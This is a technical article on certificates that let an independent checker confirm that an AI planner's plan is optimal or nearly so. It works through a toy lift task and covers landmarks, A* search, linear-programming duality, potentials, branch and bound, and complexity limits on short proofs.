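# Checkable certificates of plan quality for AI planners

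## What it takes to show that a plan is nearly the best

An AI planner is a program that takes a formal description of a situation, a goal and the available actions, and returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions leading from the situation to the goal. Many plans usually reach the same goal, but some have a much higher cost than others. A certificate of plan quality is data returned with the plan that lets a small independent program, the checker, confirm that no other plan has a much lower cost. Solvers for problems in propositional logic have had to supply comparable evidence in their competitions for years, but the first general certificates that a plan has the lowest possible cost date only from 2023.

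### Tasks, plans and costs

Most of the work on such certificates concerns classical planning, in which the planner has complete information about the current state and every action has exactly one outcome. The usual formalism is STRIPS, which dates from 1971. A STRIPS planning task consists of a finite set V of true-or-false variables, a finite set of actions, an initial state I and a goal G. A state is the set of variables that are true in it, and any state that contains all of G is a goal state. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), add effects add(*a*), delete effects del(*a*) and a non-negative integer cost. The action is applicable in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Applying it removes the variables in del(*a*) and then adds those in add(*a*), which produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

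A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state I to a goal state, where each action is applicable in the state in which it is taken. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan has the lowest cost of any plan.

A toy version of Miconic-10, a lift benchmark from the 2000 planning competition, has floors 0 to 3 and a lift that can travel between any two of them in one action. The lift starts at floor 0. Passenger A is waiting on floor 1 and wants to go to floor 3, while passenger B is waiting on floor 3 and wants to go to floor 1. Ten variables describe a state, with four for the lift's position and three for each passenger (waiting, aboard, served). The sixteen actions are twelve lift moves plus a boarding and a departure for each passenger, and every action costs 1. For example, "A boards" has the preconditions "lift at 1" and "A waiting";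 it adds "A aboard" and deletes "A waiting". The goal is to have both passengers served.

Here is a plan with seven actions.

| Step | Action | Lift at | A | B | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | (start) | 0 | waiting | waiting | 0 |
| 1 | move to 1 | 1 | waiting | waiting | 1 |
| 2 | A boards | 1 | aboard | waiting | 2 |
| 3 | move to 3 | 3 | aboard | waiting | 3 |
| 4 | A departs | 3 | served | waiting | 4 |
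| 5 | B boards | 3 | served | aboard | 5 |
| 6 | move to 1 | 1 | served | aboard | 6 |
| 7 | B departs | 1 | served | served | 7 |

### What a validator can and cannot settle

Anyone can check that plan by filling in the table row by row. A plan validator automates this by confirming that each action's preconditions hold when the action comes up, applying the effects, adding up the costs and testing the final state against the goal. The standard validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) built for tasks written in PDDL, the planning community's common input language. It checked the several thousand plans that entrants produced in the third International Planning Competition. A validator may itself have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) pointed out that the speed optimisations in VAL's code sometimes obscure how the code relates to the meaning of PDDL, and they wrote a validator with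 a formal proof of correctness.

No number of successful runs of the seven-action plan can show whether six actions would have been enough, because that depends on every other possible sequence of actions.

Brute force still works in the toy building, where at most five actions are applicable in any state, so there are fewer than 20,000 sequences of up to six actions to try. It becomes impractical for larger tasks. With 20 floors and 20 passengers, there are 20 × 3²⁰ states, about 70 billion. *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (Helmert, 2001) showed that in this lift domain a program can always find some plan in polynomial time, but deciding whether a plan within a given length exists is NP-complete. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

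Since 2004 the International Planning Competition has had a track for optimal planners, and its organisers have to check that the plans these planners produce are in fact optimal. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) reports that the organisers either computed the lowest costs in advance, using domain-specific solvers and generous computing resources, or proved lower bounds by hand. Neither method helps with a task that nobody has studied before.

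### Two bounds and the gap between them

A valid plan puts a ceiling on the least possible cost: if a plan of cost 7 exists, the optimum is at most 7. What is missing is a floor. A lower bound is a number that no plan for the task can cost less than. Write U for the cost of the plan in hand, L for the best lower bound that anyone has proved and C* for the unknown optimal cost. Then

L ≤ C* ≤ U.

The gap is the difference U − L, or the ratio U / L where a ratio is more convenient. If the difference is zero, the plan is optimal. Otherwise, a better plan could save at most that difference.

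A certificate of quality has two parts, the plan and a checkable proof of a lower bound on cost, and separate programs can check them. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025), a validator such as VAL confirms the plan and computes its cost. A second program then uses the original task, that cost and the proof to confirm that no plan has a lower cost. This design is meant for optimal plans, where the lower bound equals the plan's cost. The same two checks also work when the bound is lower, and they then guarantee that the plan's cost exceeds the optimum by at most the difference.

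Zero is always a valid lower bound on a plan's cost, since no action has a negative cost, but it is nearly always useless. A wide gap between the plan's cost and the lower bound may mean that the plan is poor, or that the plan is excellent and the bound is weak, and the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which. More computation can improve either the plan or the bound. Hansen and Zhou, in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, describe a search that finds a first plan quickly, then keeps looking for lower-cost plans while tightening a bound on how far the current one is from optimal.

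### Closing the gap for the lift

Counting the actions that every plan needs gives a first lower bound for the lift. A and B must each board and depart, which takes four actions. The lift starts at floor 0 and must visit floors 1 and 3, so every plan also needs at least one move into each of those floors. These six actions are all distinct, so every plan has at least six actions, and the seven-action plan is at most one action longer than optimal.

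This argument is easy to write as a certificate that a program can check. The certificate consists of six sets of actions: four sets with a single boarding or departure in each, the set of three moves into floor 1, and the set of three moves into floor 3. To test a set, the checker removes its actions from the task and works out which variables could become true if nothing true ever became false again. If part of the goal is unreachable even then, every plan needs at least one action from the set, which planning researchers call a landmark. After confirming that the sets do not overlap, the checker can add up the lowest action cost in each. The check does not depend on how the planner found the sets.

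Proving that a plan needs at least seven actions, rather than six, requires an argument about the order of the actions. In a six-action plan, four actions would be for the passengers, leaving exactly two lift moves, one into floor 1 and one into floor 3.

- If it goes to 1 and then to 3, B can board only after the last move. The lift never returns to floor 1, and B does not arrive.
- If it goes to 3 and then to 1, A can board only after the last move, and for the same reason never reaches floor 3.

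Every plan needs at least three moves and four passenger actions. This raises the lower bound to 7 and closes the gap between the bound and the plan's length.

Büchner, Keller and Helmert (2021), in *Exploiting Cyclic Dependencies in Landmark Heuristics*, turned this reasoning into a general rule. If *n* landmarks depend on each other in a circle, a plan must use them at least *n* + 1 times in total. If it used each exactly once, whichever came first would have to come after its predecessor in the circle, which is impossible. Their example is the lift puzzle with a truck, which starts at A, and two packages that have to change places between locations B and C. Some drive to B has to come before the last drive to C, because a package must get from B to C, and the reverse holds for the other package. Counting landmarks again gives 6, but their rule gives 7.

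With two passengers, the missing action is easy to find, but in general this is the hard part. Helmert's hardness proof starts from the same count of one pickup and one drop for each item and one visit to each location. The remaining problem is to find how many locations need a second visit. If we draw an arrow from each passenger's starting floor to their destination, the floors that the lift visits twice must include at least one floor from every cycle of arrows. Finding the smallest such set is a well-known NP-complete problem. The lift example has only one cycle, 1 → 3 → 1, so one repeat visit is enough.

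In this domain, proving that a plan is near the best takes much less computation than proving that it is the best. Let P be the number of passengers and F the number of floors where somebody waits or wants to go, and let the lift start on some other floor. The count gives a lower bound of 2P + F steps. A simple plan tours all F floors twice, picking everybody up on the first tour and dropping them off on the second, which takes at most 2P + 2F steps. Since each passenger adds at most two floors to F, this plan is never longer than one and a half times the lower bound, however large the building. Checking that guarantee takes only a few additions, but bringing the ratio down to 1 may require a search too large to run.

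### Heuristics and A* search

Most optimal planners do not reason about circles of arrows. They search, and the lower bound comes out of the search. A heuristic is a function *h* that estimates, for any state, the cost still to pay before reaching the goal. It is admissible if it never overestimates that cost. It is consistent if, whenever an action of cost *c* leads from state *s* to state *s′*,

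h(s) ≤ c + h(s′),

so that taking an action never lowers the estimate by more than the action's cost. Consistency is the more convenient property to check. Write down the inequality for each step of any plan, with *h* equal to zero at the goal, and add them up. The intermediate estimates cancel, leaving *h* of the initial state on one side and the cost of the plan on the other. A consistent heuristic is thus automatically admissible, and one can test it action by action, whereas admissibility on its own compares each estimate with a true remaining cost that may be unknown. The dual solutions of linear programming, sets of prices that imply a lower bound, get their usefulness from the same kind of cancellation.

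*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A*, the classic heuristic search algorithm. A* keeps a list of open states, which it has reached but not yet explored. For each open state it computes *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost of the cheapest route found so far to that state and *h* is the heuristic estimate of the remaining cost to a goal. It repeatedly takes the open state with the smallest *f*, stops if that state is a goal, and otherwise generates its successors. The paper illustrates this with a road map, where *h* is the airline distance to the destination, which is never longer than the distance by road.

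Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* returns an optimal path whenever *h* is a lower bound on the remaining cost. (Their paper calls an algorithm "admissible" if it always finds an optimal path; the term now describes the heuristic.) The proof relies on the fact that, until the search ends, some open state lies on an optimal path and has an *f* (the cost so far plus *h*) no greater than the optimal cost C*. A* would select that state before any goal reached at a higher cost. So throughout the search, the smallest *f* among the open states is a lower bound on the cost of every plan.

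This happens in the lift task. Let *h* count two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger aboard, and one for each floor, other than the lift's current one, where somebody still waits or wants to go. At the start *h* is 6, the same as the counting bound. Moving to floor 1 keeps *f* at 6, and so does boarding A. When the lift leaves floor 1, *f* rises to at least 7, because B will need that floor later. The same happens if the lift goes to floor 3 first, with the floors and passengers swapped. Only five states, including the initial one, have *f* = 6. After A* explores them, every open state has an *f* of 7 or more, which establishes the same bound as the argument by cases.

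Someone who receives only the finished plan doesn't get the lower bound, which existed in the planner's memory and depended on the heuristic being admissible and the code being free of bugs. Neither is a safe assumption. Hart and colleagues already considered replacing the straight-line distance on their map with the sum of its horizontal and vertical parts, a larger estimate that often makes the search faster. With it, they wrote, A* finds an optimal path "usually, but not always". The path itself doesn't show whether it is optimal. To turn a run of A* into a certificate, the planner has to write down why the explored states lead to no better plan and why it was valid to rule out the rest using the heuristic, in steps small enough for a checker to replay.

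### Why an overseer might ask for one

With a certificate, someone can check plans from a planner they did not write, such as a large commercial system or one whose search relies on a neural network, without rerunning the planner, testing it on tasks with known answers, or following its reasoning through perhaps billions of states. A second run would repeat any error in the first, and success on test tasks says little about the next task. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue in *Certifying Algorithms* that, for software in general, the user can accept a certified answer without trusting the program or understanding how it found the answer or the evidence for it. The user does have to understand why the evidence proves the answer correct. Mehlhorn adds in his lecture slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, that a developer could keep the program secret and publish only the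 checker.

Mugdan and colleagues note that a certificate guarantees that the planner was right on one input, not that it will be right on every input. The guarantee for the one input is often more useful to an overseer. The gap between the plan and the lower bound also helps with decisions, even when it isn't zero. If a plan has 7 actions and the lower bound is 6, further search can save at most one action, and the overseer can judge whether that is worth the wait.

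The guarantee also applies only to the formal task. If a real lift uses far more energy going up than going down, a proof that no plan has fewer than seven actions does not show which plan uses the least electricity. Hart and colleagues gave the same warning about their path-finding problem in 1968, when they wrote that the investigator's first responsibility is to make sure that the model represents the problem adequately.

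How widely the approach applies depends on three questions. The first is which planning problems have certificates short enough to write down and check, given that even the lift domain is NP-complete. The second is what happens to the lower bound when a planner learns its heuristic from data, with no proof that the estimates never exceed the true cost, and whether machine-checked heuristics can restore the guarantee. The third is how much of the approach carries over to agents built on language models, which often have no formal list of actions, goals and costs for a checker to use.

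## The first checkable lower bounds, from duality and shortest paths

Counting gave a lower bound of six for the lift, and an argument about order raised it to seven. Linear programming is a general way to find and check such bounds. A linear program is the problem of finding the smallest (or largest) value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of the same variables.

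### Multipliers that prove a bound

The online lecture notes *Convex Optimization Notes* start with a student planning a week's work. Let x₁ be the hours spent on research and x₂ the hours spent on courses. An hour of research work yields 2 units of research progress and 1 unit of course preparation, while an hour of course work yields 1 and 2. The student needs at least 6 units of progress and 9 of preparation. A research hour costs 5 units of strain and a course hour costs 4. The problem is then to

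minimise 5x₁ + 4x₂
subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6, x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 9, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

One hour of research and four of course work meet both requirements, at a cost of 21. To see that no schedule costs less, double the first requirement and add the second:

2(2x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ + 2x₂) = 5x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 2·6 + 9 = 21.

The left side is the cost itself, so every schedule costs at least 21. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the whole certificate.

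Other multipliers may give a weaker bound, or a sum that does not directly bound the cost. With 1 and 1, the sum is 3x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 15. Hours cannot be negative, so the cost is at least 3x₁ + 3x₂, and hence at least 15. With 3 and 1, the sum is 7x₁ + 5x₂ ≥ 27. This inequality is true, but 27 is not a lower bound on the cost, because the coefficients 7 and 5 are larger than the costs 5 and 4. Weinberg's lecture notes *COS 330* (2025) give two tests for multipliers. To be valid, they must not be negative, since a negative multiplier would reverse an inequality. To be useful in a problem that minimises cost, they must give each variable a combined coefficient no larger than its cost.

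In general, let x be the list of variables, c their costs, and let each row of a matrix A, with the matching entry of b, hold one constraint. The original program, called the primal, and its dual are

primal: minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, x ≥ 0
dual: maximise bᵀy subject to Aᵀy ≤ c, y ≥ 0.

The list y has one multiplier per constraint, and any y that satisfies the dual's constraints is a dual solution. Weak duality is the theorem that bᵀy ≤ cᵀx for every dual solution y and every primal solution x. The proof takes two lines:

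bᵀy ≤ (Ax)ᵀy, because Ax ≥ b and y ≥ 0;
(Ax)ᵀy = xᵀ(Aᵀy) ≤ cᵀx, because Aᵀy ≤ c and x ≥ 0.

The proof doesn't depend on where y came from. The multipliers can come from a buggy solver, a guess or a trained neural network (as in the learned cost partitioning of 2026), and the bound holds if they pass the two tests. Poor multipliers that pass give a weak but valid bound. Many solvers round their numbers, so a careful checker redoes the sums in exact fractions.

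The count for the lift has this form too, with sixteen variables that each count how often a plan uses one action. Each of the six landmark sets gives the constraint that a plan uses its actions at least once in total. If every constraint has the multiplier 1, no action's combined coefficient exceeds its cost of 1, because the sets do not overlap, and the bound is 6. The rule of Büchner and colleagues for landmarks in a circle gives a stronger constraint: a plan must move into floors 1 and 3 at least three times in total. Replacing the two separate floor constraints with this one raises the bound to 4 + 3 = 7.

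### Why linear programs always have exact certificates

Weak duality leaves open whether good multipliers exist. Strong duality settles it: if the primal has a solution and its cost has a finite minimum, then some dual solution proves exactly that minimum. The reason is Farkas' lemma, which concerns constraints that nothing can satisfy. For any A and b, exactly one of these is true:

- some x ≥ 0 satisfies Ax ≥ b;
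- some y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy ≤ 0 and bᵀy > 0.

The multipliers in the second case add the constraints up to a contradiction. The lecture notes *Linear Programming* (2016) have a small example in which 2x + y ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 2, with neither variable negative. Subtracting the first from the second leaves −x ≥ 1, which is impossible. (In the lemma's form the first constraint reads −2x − y ≥ −1, and both multipliers are 1.)

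A checker relies only on the easy half of the lemma, that the two cases exclude each other. Goemans, Kumar and Sitchinava (2008), in *Advanced Algorithms*, prove that half in one sentence for a version with equations. The harder half is that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Its proof is geometric. The right-hand sides b for which the constraints have a solution form a closed convex cone. If b lies outside the cone, a flat surface separates b from it, and the surface's coefficients are the multipliers.

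Strong duality can be derived from Farkas' lemma by adding a budget that is too small. If the student caps strain at 20, this adds the constraint −5x₁ − 4x₂ ≥ −20. No schedule meets all three constraints, so by the lemma some multipliers combine them into a contradiction. With multipliers 2, 1 and 1, the left sides cancel, leaving 0 ≥ 12 + 9 − 20 = 1. The multipliers on the two original requirements are the same ones that proved the bound of 21. The same step works for any budget below the true minimum. The budget's multiplier cannot be zero, because then the original requirements would already contradict each other. Dividing all the multipliers by it gives a dual solution whose bound is above the budget. Budgets can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and *Convex Optimization Notes* uses a further fact about cones to show that some dual solution reaches the minimum itself. The notes also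 state these theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### Potentials are consistent heuristics

Every planning task is a shortest-path problem on a graph whose nodes are the states. An action that leads from one state to another is an edge whose length is the action's cost. If a task has several goal states, adding a zero-length edge from each of them to one extra node gives the graph a single goal.

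This problem can be written as a linear program that has one variable per edge, for how often the path uses it, and minimises the total cost. The constraints, one per state, require the path to leave the initial state once more than it enters, enter the goal once more than it leaves, and enter and leave every other state equally often. The program also allows fractions, such as half a path along one route and half along another, but these don't lower the minimum cost. Ye, Han and Lin point out in *A Note on the Connection between the Primal-Dual and the A\* Algorithm* that the cost is lowest only if every fraction travels along a shortest path. Righini gives the algebraic reason in *The s − t shortest path problem*. The constraint matrix is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1. Since the right-hand sides are whole numbers, every corner of the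 solution region is therefore a whole-number solution.

The dual has one multiplier per state, because the primal has one constraint per state. Since those constraints are equations, a multiplier may have either sign, and only the differences between multipliers matter. Choose the signs so that the values count down to zero at the goal, and write p(s) for the value at state s, its potential. The dual is then to

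maximise p(I) subject to p(goal) = 0 and p(s) − p(s′) ≤ c
for every action of cost c that leads from s to s′.

Moving p(s′) to the other side gives p(s) ≤ c + p(s′), which is the definition of a consistent heuristic. The dual solutions of the shortest-path program are therefore exactly the consistent heuristics, and each one's value at the initial state is a lower bound on plan cost. Some definitions also require the estimates to be non-negative. Replacing negative values with zero keeps a potential valid because, as Righini shows, taking the larger of two valid potentials at each state gives another valid potential. By strong duality, when a plan exists, the best potential gives a lower bound equal to the optimal cost.

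The estimate *h* used earlier for the lift is such a potential. It adds the number of passenger actions still needed to the number of other floors still to visit. Boarding or departing lowers the passenger part by one and leaves the floor part unchanged. A move lowers the floor part by at most one. Once both passengers are served, *h* is zero. These three observations cover all 120 transitions among the 36 states of the toy building, so *h*(I) = 6 proves the lower bound of six.

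| State in the seven-action plan | *h* | Potential after A* raises it |
|---|---|---|
| start | 6 | 7 |
| after "move to 1" | 5 | 6 |
| after "A boards" | 4 | 5 |
| after "move to 3" | 4 | 4 |
| after "A departs" | 3 | 3 |
| after "B boards" | 2 | 2 |
| after "move to 1" | 1 | 1 |
| after "B departs" | 0 | 0 |

*h* falls by one at every step except "move to 3", which costs 1 but leaves *h* at 4. That step accounts for the whole gap between 7 and 6. In general, a path and a potential are both optimal exactly when the potential falls by the full cost of every step on the path. This rule is called complementary slackness.

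### What A* proves while it runs

A* closes that gap by changing the potential. Ye and colleagues prove that, on a graph with positive costs, A* with a consistent heuristic is equivalent to the primal-dual algorithm for linear programs. That algorithm starts from a dual solution and tries to build a path from edges whose constraints hold with equality. If those edges don't complete a path, it shifts the potentials just far enough for another edge to qualify, which also raises the lower bound. Starting from zero everywhere was already known to give Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths without a heuristic. Starting from the heuristic gives A*, step for step, if both algorithms break ties in the same way.

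At any moment of the search, let F be the smallest *g* + *h* among the open states. In potentials that count down to the goal, the dual solution that A* has built so far is

p(s) = F − g(s) if A* has explored s, and p(s) = h(s) otherwise.

Its value at the initial state is F. In the lift task, A* explores the five states with *f* = 6, after which F is 7 and each of those five states has a potential one higher than *h*. The last column of the table shows the resulting potentials along the plan. Raising a state's potential can break only the constraints on transitions from it to states whose potentials were not raised. There are nine such transitions, and all of them satisfy their constraints. The certificate for a lower bound of seven is therefore the rule for *h* with five listed exceptions.

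Ye and colleagues also track the gap during the run, which is the cost of the best route found to the goal minus the largest *f* among explored states. The gap never grows, and it reaches zero when A* selects the goal. If A* runs out of open states, F no longer has an upper limit, so the dual has no maximum and the task has no plan.

If *h* is admissible but not consistent, these potentials may violate a constraint. F is still a lower bound, because some open state on an optimal path has an *f* of at most C*. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* proves this using the state right after the last one on the path that A* has explored by a minimum-cost route.

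To check the bound F, an outsider would need the list of explored states with their *g* values and a proof that *h* is admissible. The checker then confirms four things:

- the initial state is on the list with *g* = 0;
- no goal state is on the list;
- no step between two listed states gives a cheaper route than the *g* value listed;
- every step of cost c from a listed state s to an unlisted state s′ has g(s) + c + h(s′) ≥ F.

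Every plan has to leave the list somewhere, and by the last test it costs at least F when it does.

Such checks take little computation when the graph is small enough to write out in full. Rizkallah, in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, wrote a checker for the distances from one node to all others and proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. For each node reachable from the source, the certificate holds its distance, the last edge of a shortest path to it, and the number of edges on that path. The checker tests that the source has distance 0, that no edge gives a shorter route to a node than its stated distance, and that every other reachable node's distance equals the previous node's distance plus the length of the last edge. The program and proof together take about 450 lines. *Verifying Shortest Paths in Linear Time* (2024) compares checking a certificate with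 computing the paths. When edge lengths may be negative, the Bellman-Ford algorithm takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of edges, while checking a certificate takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

Even one pass over the 70 billion states of the building with 20 floors and 20 passengers takes too long. For this building, the potential has to be a short rule, with a proof that covers all the transitions at once, as the three observations did for *h*.

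### Weighted A* and its promise

Planners often accept a somewhat worse plan in return for a faster search. Weighted A* selects open states by *g* + *w*·*h*, with a weight *w* above 1, which favours states that seem close to the goal. If *h* is admissible, the plan it returns costs at most *w* times the optimum, the guarantee that *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*’s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (2019) takes as its starting point. The proof uses the same open state on an optimal path. For that state,

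g + w·h ≤ w(g + h) ≤ w·C*,

and weighted A* selects a goal of cost U only if U is no larger than the value of every open state. Hence U ≤ w·C*, and U / w is a lower bound.

That bound can be very loose. If weighted A* with *w* = 2 returns the seven-action plan for the lift, it guarantees that every plan costs at least 3.5, and so at least 4, though *h*(I) alone gives a lower bound of 6. The weight fixes the guarantee before the search begins, so the guarantee has to cover the worst case. The smallest unweighted *g* + *h* among the open states gives a lower bound specific to that run, provided the search reopens a state whenever it finds a lower-cost route to it.

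An outsider also cannot check the guarantee U ≤ *w*·C* from the plan and the weight alone. It is a theorem about an algorithm, so it applies to a plan only if the program really ran that algorithm with an admissible *h*. To check the unweighted bound, an outsider needs the list of explored states described above but does not have to trust the order of the search. Using *w*·*h* as the potential would not work, because it satisfies the dual constraints for a task whose costs are all *w* times higher, and dividing it by *w* only gives *h* again.

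A search can also run from both ends at once. With a consistent heuristic for each direction, each search maintains its own dual solution, and Righini's algorithm stops when the larger of the two lower bounds equals the cost of the best path found. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) studies how to search from both ends for plans within a set factor of the optimum, which had received much less study than searching for them from one end.

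### Branch and bound, and gaps that multipliers cannot close

Many problems need whole-number answers, and for these the bound from linear duality may fall short of the optimum. One example is finding the smallest vertex cover of a graph, which is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. In a triangle with corners a, b and c, any two corners cover all the edges but one corner does not, so the optimum is 2. The integer program for this problem minimises x_a + x_b + x_c subject to x_a + x_b ≥ 1, x_b + x_c ≥ 1 and x_a + x_c ≥ 1, where each variable is 1 if its corner is chosen and 0 otherwise.

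The linear relaxation drops the whole-number requirement. It then allows ½ for every corner, a total of 1.5. Giving each edge constraint the multiplier ½ proves x_a + x_b + x_c ≥ 1.5, so 1.5 is the exact minimum of the relaxation, and no choice of multipliers can prove more. The difference between 1.5 and 2 is the integrality gap. (Many authors use the term for the ratio.)

For one triangle, the relaxation's 1.5 can be rounded up to the optimum of 2, because the number of corners must be whole. For two separate triangles, the relaxation gives 3 and the optimum is 4, so rounding doesn't help. The ratio is worse in a large graph with an edge between every pair of its n nodes, where the relaxation gives n/2 but a cover needs n − 1 nodes, almost twice as many.

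Branch and bound closes such gaps by splitting the problem into cases. In the triangle, a is either chosen or not. If x_a = 1, covering the edge between b and c requires at least one more corner, for a total of at least 2. If x_a = 0, covering the other two edges requires both b and c, so the total is also at least 2. Each case is a linear program with its own multipliers. For larger problems, the solver keeps splitting until each case either has a bound that reaches the cost of the best whole-number solution found or has no solution, which Farkas multipliers can show. The smallest bound among the open cases is a lower bound for the whole problem, like the smallest *f* in A*. Solvers report the gap between that bound and the cost of the best solution while they run, so a user can stop when the gap is small enough.

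The reported gap is only a number in a log, so to check it, an outsider would need the full tree of cases and the multipliers for each leaf. They would also have to confirm that the cases cover every possibility. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and proof formats for integer programs are designed to record it compactly.

Some whole-number problems have no gap. Weinberg notes that the relaxation of vertex cover is exact on bipartite graphs, whose nodes form two groups with edges only between the groups. Nirkhe (2026), in *Linear programming III*, contrasts vertex cover with network flow, where the corners of the solution region are always whole-number solutions. Shortest path is a flow problem, so a potential over all the states of a planning task can always prove the optimal cost, but this requires one constraint for every transition. A program that only counts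 actions is far smaller, with sixteen variables for the lift, but it ignores their order. For example, a whole-number solution with one move into floor 1, one move into floor 3 and each passenger action once satisfies all six landmark constraints at a cost of 6, but no ordering of those six actions is a plan.

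## Which planning problems can have short certificates

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no proof method can give every planning task a certificate that is both as exact as a potential over all states and as small as a count of actions.

Call a certificate short if its size is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of the task description and a checker can process it in polynomial time. The relevant classes of yes-or-no problems are:

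- P, which a program can solve in polynomial time;
- NP, in which every "yes" has a short certificate;
- coNP, in which every "no" has a short certificate;
- PSPACE, which a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

NP lies inside PSPACE, because a program can try every possible short certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

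### Why some lower bounds should have no short proof

Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. Deciding whether a task has a plan with at most *k* actions is also PSPACE-complete.

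Polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a task has a plan. A task with *n* variables has at most 2ⁿ states, so its shortest plan, if one exists, has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. To test whether a plan of length N leads from one state to another, a program tries every possible halfway state and tests both halves in the same way. Each level of this recursion halves the length, so the program needs only about *n* levels and stores a few states at each, though it can take exponential time. To prove hardness, Bylander turned the steps of a Turing machine with limited memory into actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input.

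Planning stays PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two positive preconditions and two effects. When each action has one precondition and one effect, the exact complexity is still unknown, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026).

The consequence for certificates takes four steps.

1. A whole number L is a valid lower bound exactly when no plan costs L − 1 or less. Deciding whether L is valid is therefore the bounded-plan problem with "yes" and "no" swapped.
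2. A program with polynomial memory can swap its final answer, so this problem is PSPACE-complete too.
3. Suppose that every valid lower bound had a short certificate. The problem would then be in NP.
4. Every problem in PSPACE translates into it, so all of PSPACE would be in NP, and NP would equal PSPACE.

Certifying that a given plan is optimal can be as hard as certifying that an arbitrary task is unsolvable, even if the plan has only one action. Take any task with *n* binary variables in which every action costs 1, and add an action "give up" that has no preconditions, makes the whole goal true and costs 2ⁿ. This cost has only *n* + 1 binary digits, so the task description stays short. The plan consisting only of "give up" is optimal exactly when the original task is unsolvable, because if the original task were solvable, it would have a plan costing less than 2ⁿ.

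### Plans too long to write down

Sometimes the plan itself is not short. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A STRIPS task can describe this with 3*n* variables for the positions and 6*n* actions, but the shortest plan has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 20 disks, the task has 60 variables and 120 actions, and the shortest plan has 1,048,575 moves.

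The lower bound for the Tower of Hanoi has a very short proof. Before the largest disk can move, the other *n* − 1 disks must all move to one other peg, and after its last move they must all move again, to the target peg. If T(n) is the least number of moves, then T(n) ≥ 2T(n − 1) + 1, so T(n) ≥ 2ⁿ − 1.

The plan also has a short description in terms of macros, which *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs* (2011) defines as sequences of actions and other macros. The macro for moving *n* disks consists of a macro for *n* − 1 disks, a move of the largest disk, and another macro for *n* − 1 disks. A checker can work out the preconditions, net effects and cost of each macro once, so it can validate the million moves without simulating them. For one class of tasks with exponentially long plans, the paper gives an algorithm that finds a plan in this form in polynomial time.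 If every solvable task had a plan with a short macro description, solvability would be in NP, so some tasks have no such plan unless, again, NP equals PSPACE.

Exponentially long plans also occur in competition domains. Helmert (2006), in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice*, found them in Airport, which models aircraft moving between taxiways that block one another, and in a corrected version of Assembly, where some parts must be put into an object and later removed. In Helmert's Assembly tasks, these temporary parts mean that completing object *n* involves building objects *n* − 1 and *n* − 2 separately, so the shortest plans grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers.

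### When plans are short

If a task allows only plans of polynomial length, a plan of cost at most *k* is a short certificate that the optimal cost is at most *k*, and the bounded-plan problem drops from PSPACE to NP. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves that, for a related planning language, plan existence is NP-complete for a fixed plan length and PSPACE-complete in general.

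Deciding whether a lower bound is valid is now coNP-complete. A plan below the bound proves the bound wrong, but a valid bound may have no equally short proof. If every valid bound had a short certificate, this problem would be in NP, and NP would equal coNP. That is a weaker claim than NP = PSPACE, but most researchers think it is also false. The same argument applies to the lift, where plans never need more than 2P + 2F actions but finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

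These results concern the worst cases in infinite families of tasks, and "polynomial" has no meaning for a single task. Many large tasks have very short certificates. Suppose all 20 passengers in the 20-floor building want to go up, and the lift starts at floor 0 with nobody waiting there. The lift can serve them in one tour from bottom to top. This plan has exactly 2P + F actions, which equals the counting bound, so a checker can confirm that it is optimal without examining the 70 billion states. If many separate pairs of passengers want to swap floors, each pair adds one repeat visit, and a list of the pairs proves that these visits are necessary.

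When cycles overlap, adding up the rule for separate cycles can give a bound below the optimum. Suppose six passengers travel between three floors, one for each ordered pair of floors. Counting gives a lower bound of 12 + 3 = 15. Every two floors form a cycle, so the lift has to revisit at least one floor of each pair. That requires revisiting two floors, which makes the optimum 17. But no two of these cycles are disjoint, so the rule for separate cycles gives a bound of only 16. The floors to revisit form a vertex cover of a triangle, and the multipliers of ½ from the earlier triangle example give a bound of 1.5 repeat visits, which rounds up to 2. With larger graphs, rounding up is no longer enough to reach the optimum.

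### Settling for nearly optimal

In general, allowing a gap between a plan's cost and the optimum does not make short certificates possible. Suppose "give up" costs *r* · 2ⁿ, where *r* is, for example, a million. The one-action plan is then optimal if the original task has no plan, and costs more than a million times the optimum if it has one. A certificate that the one-action plan is within a factor of a million of the optimum would therefore prove that the original task is unsolvable, so short certificates for all such cases would still imply NP = PSPACE.

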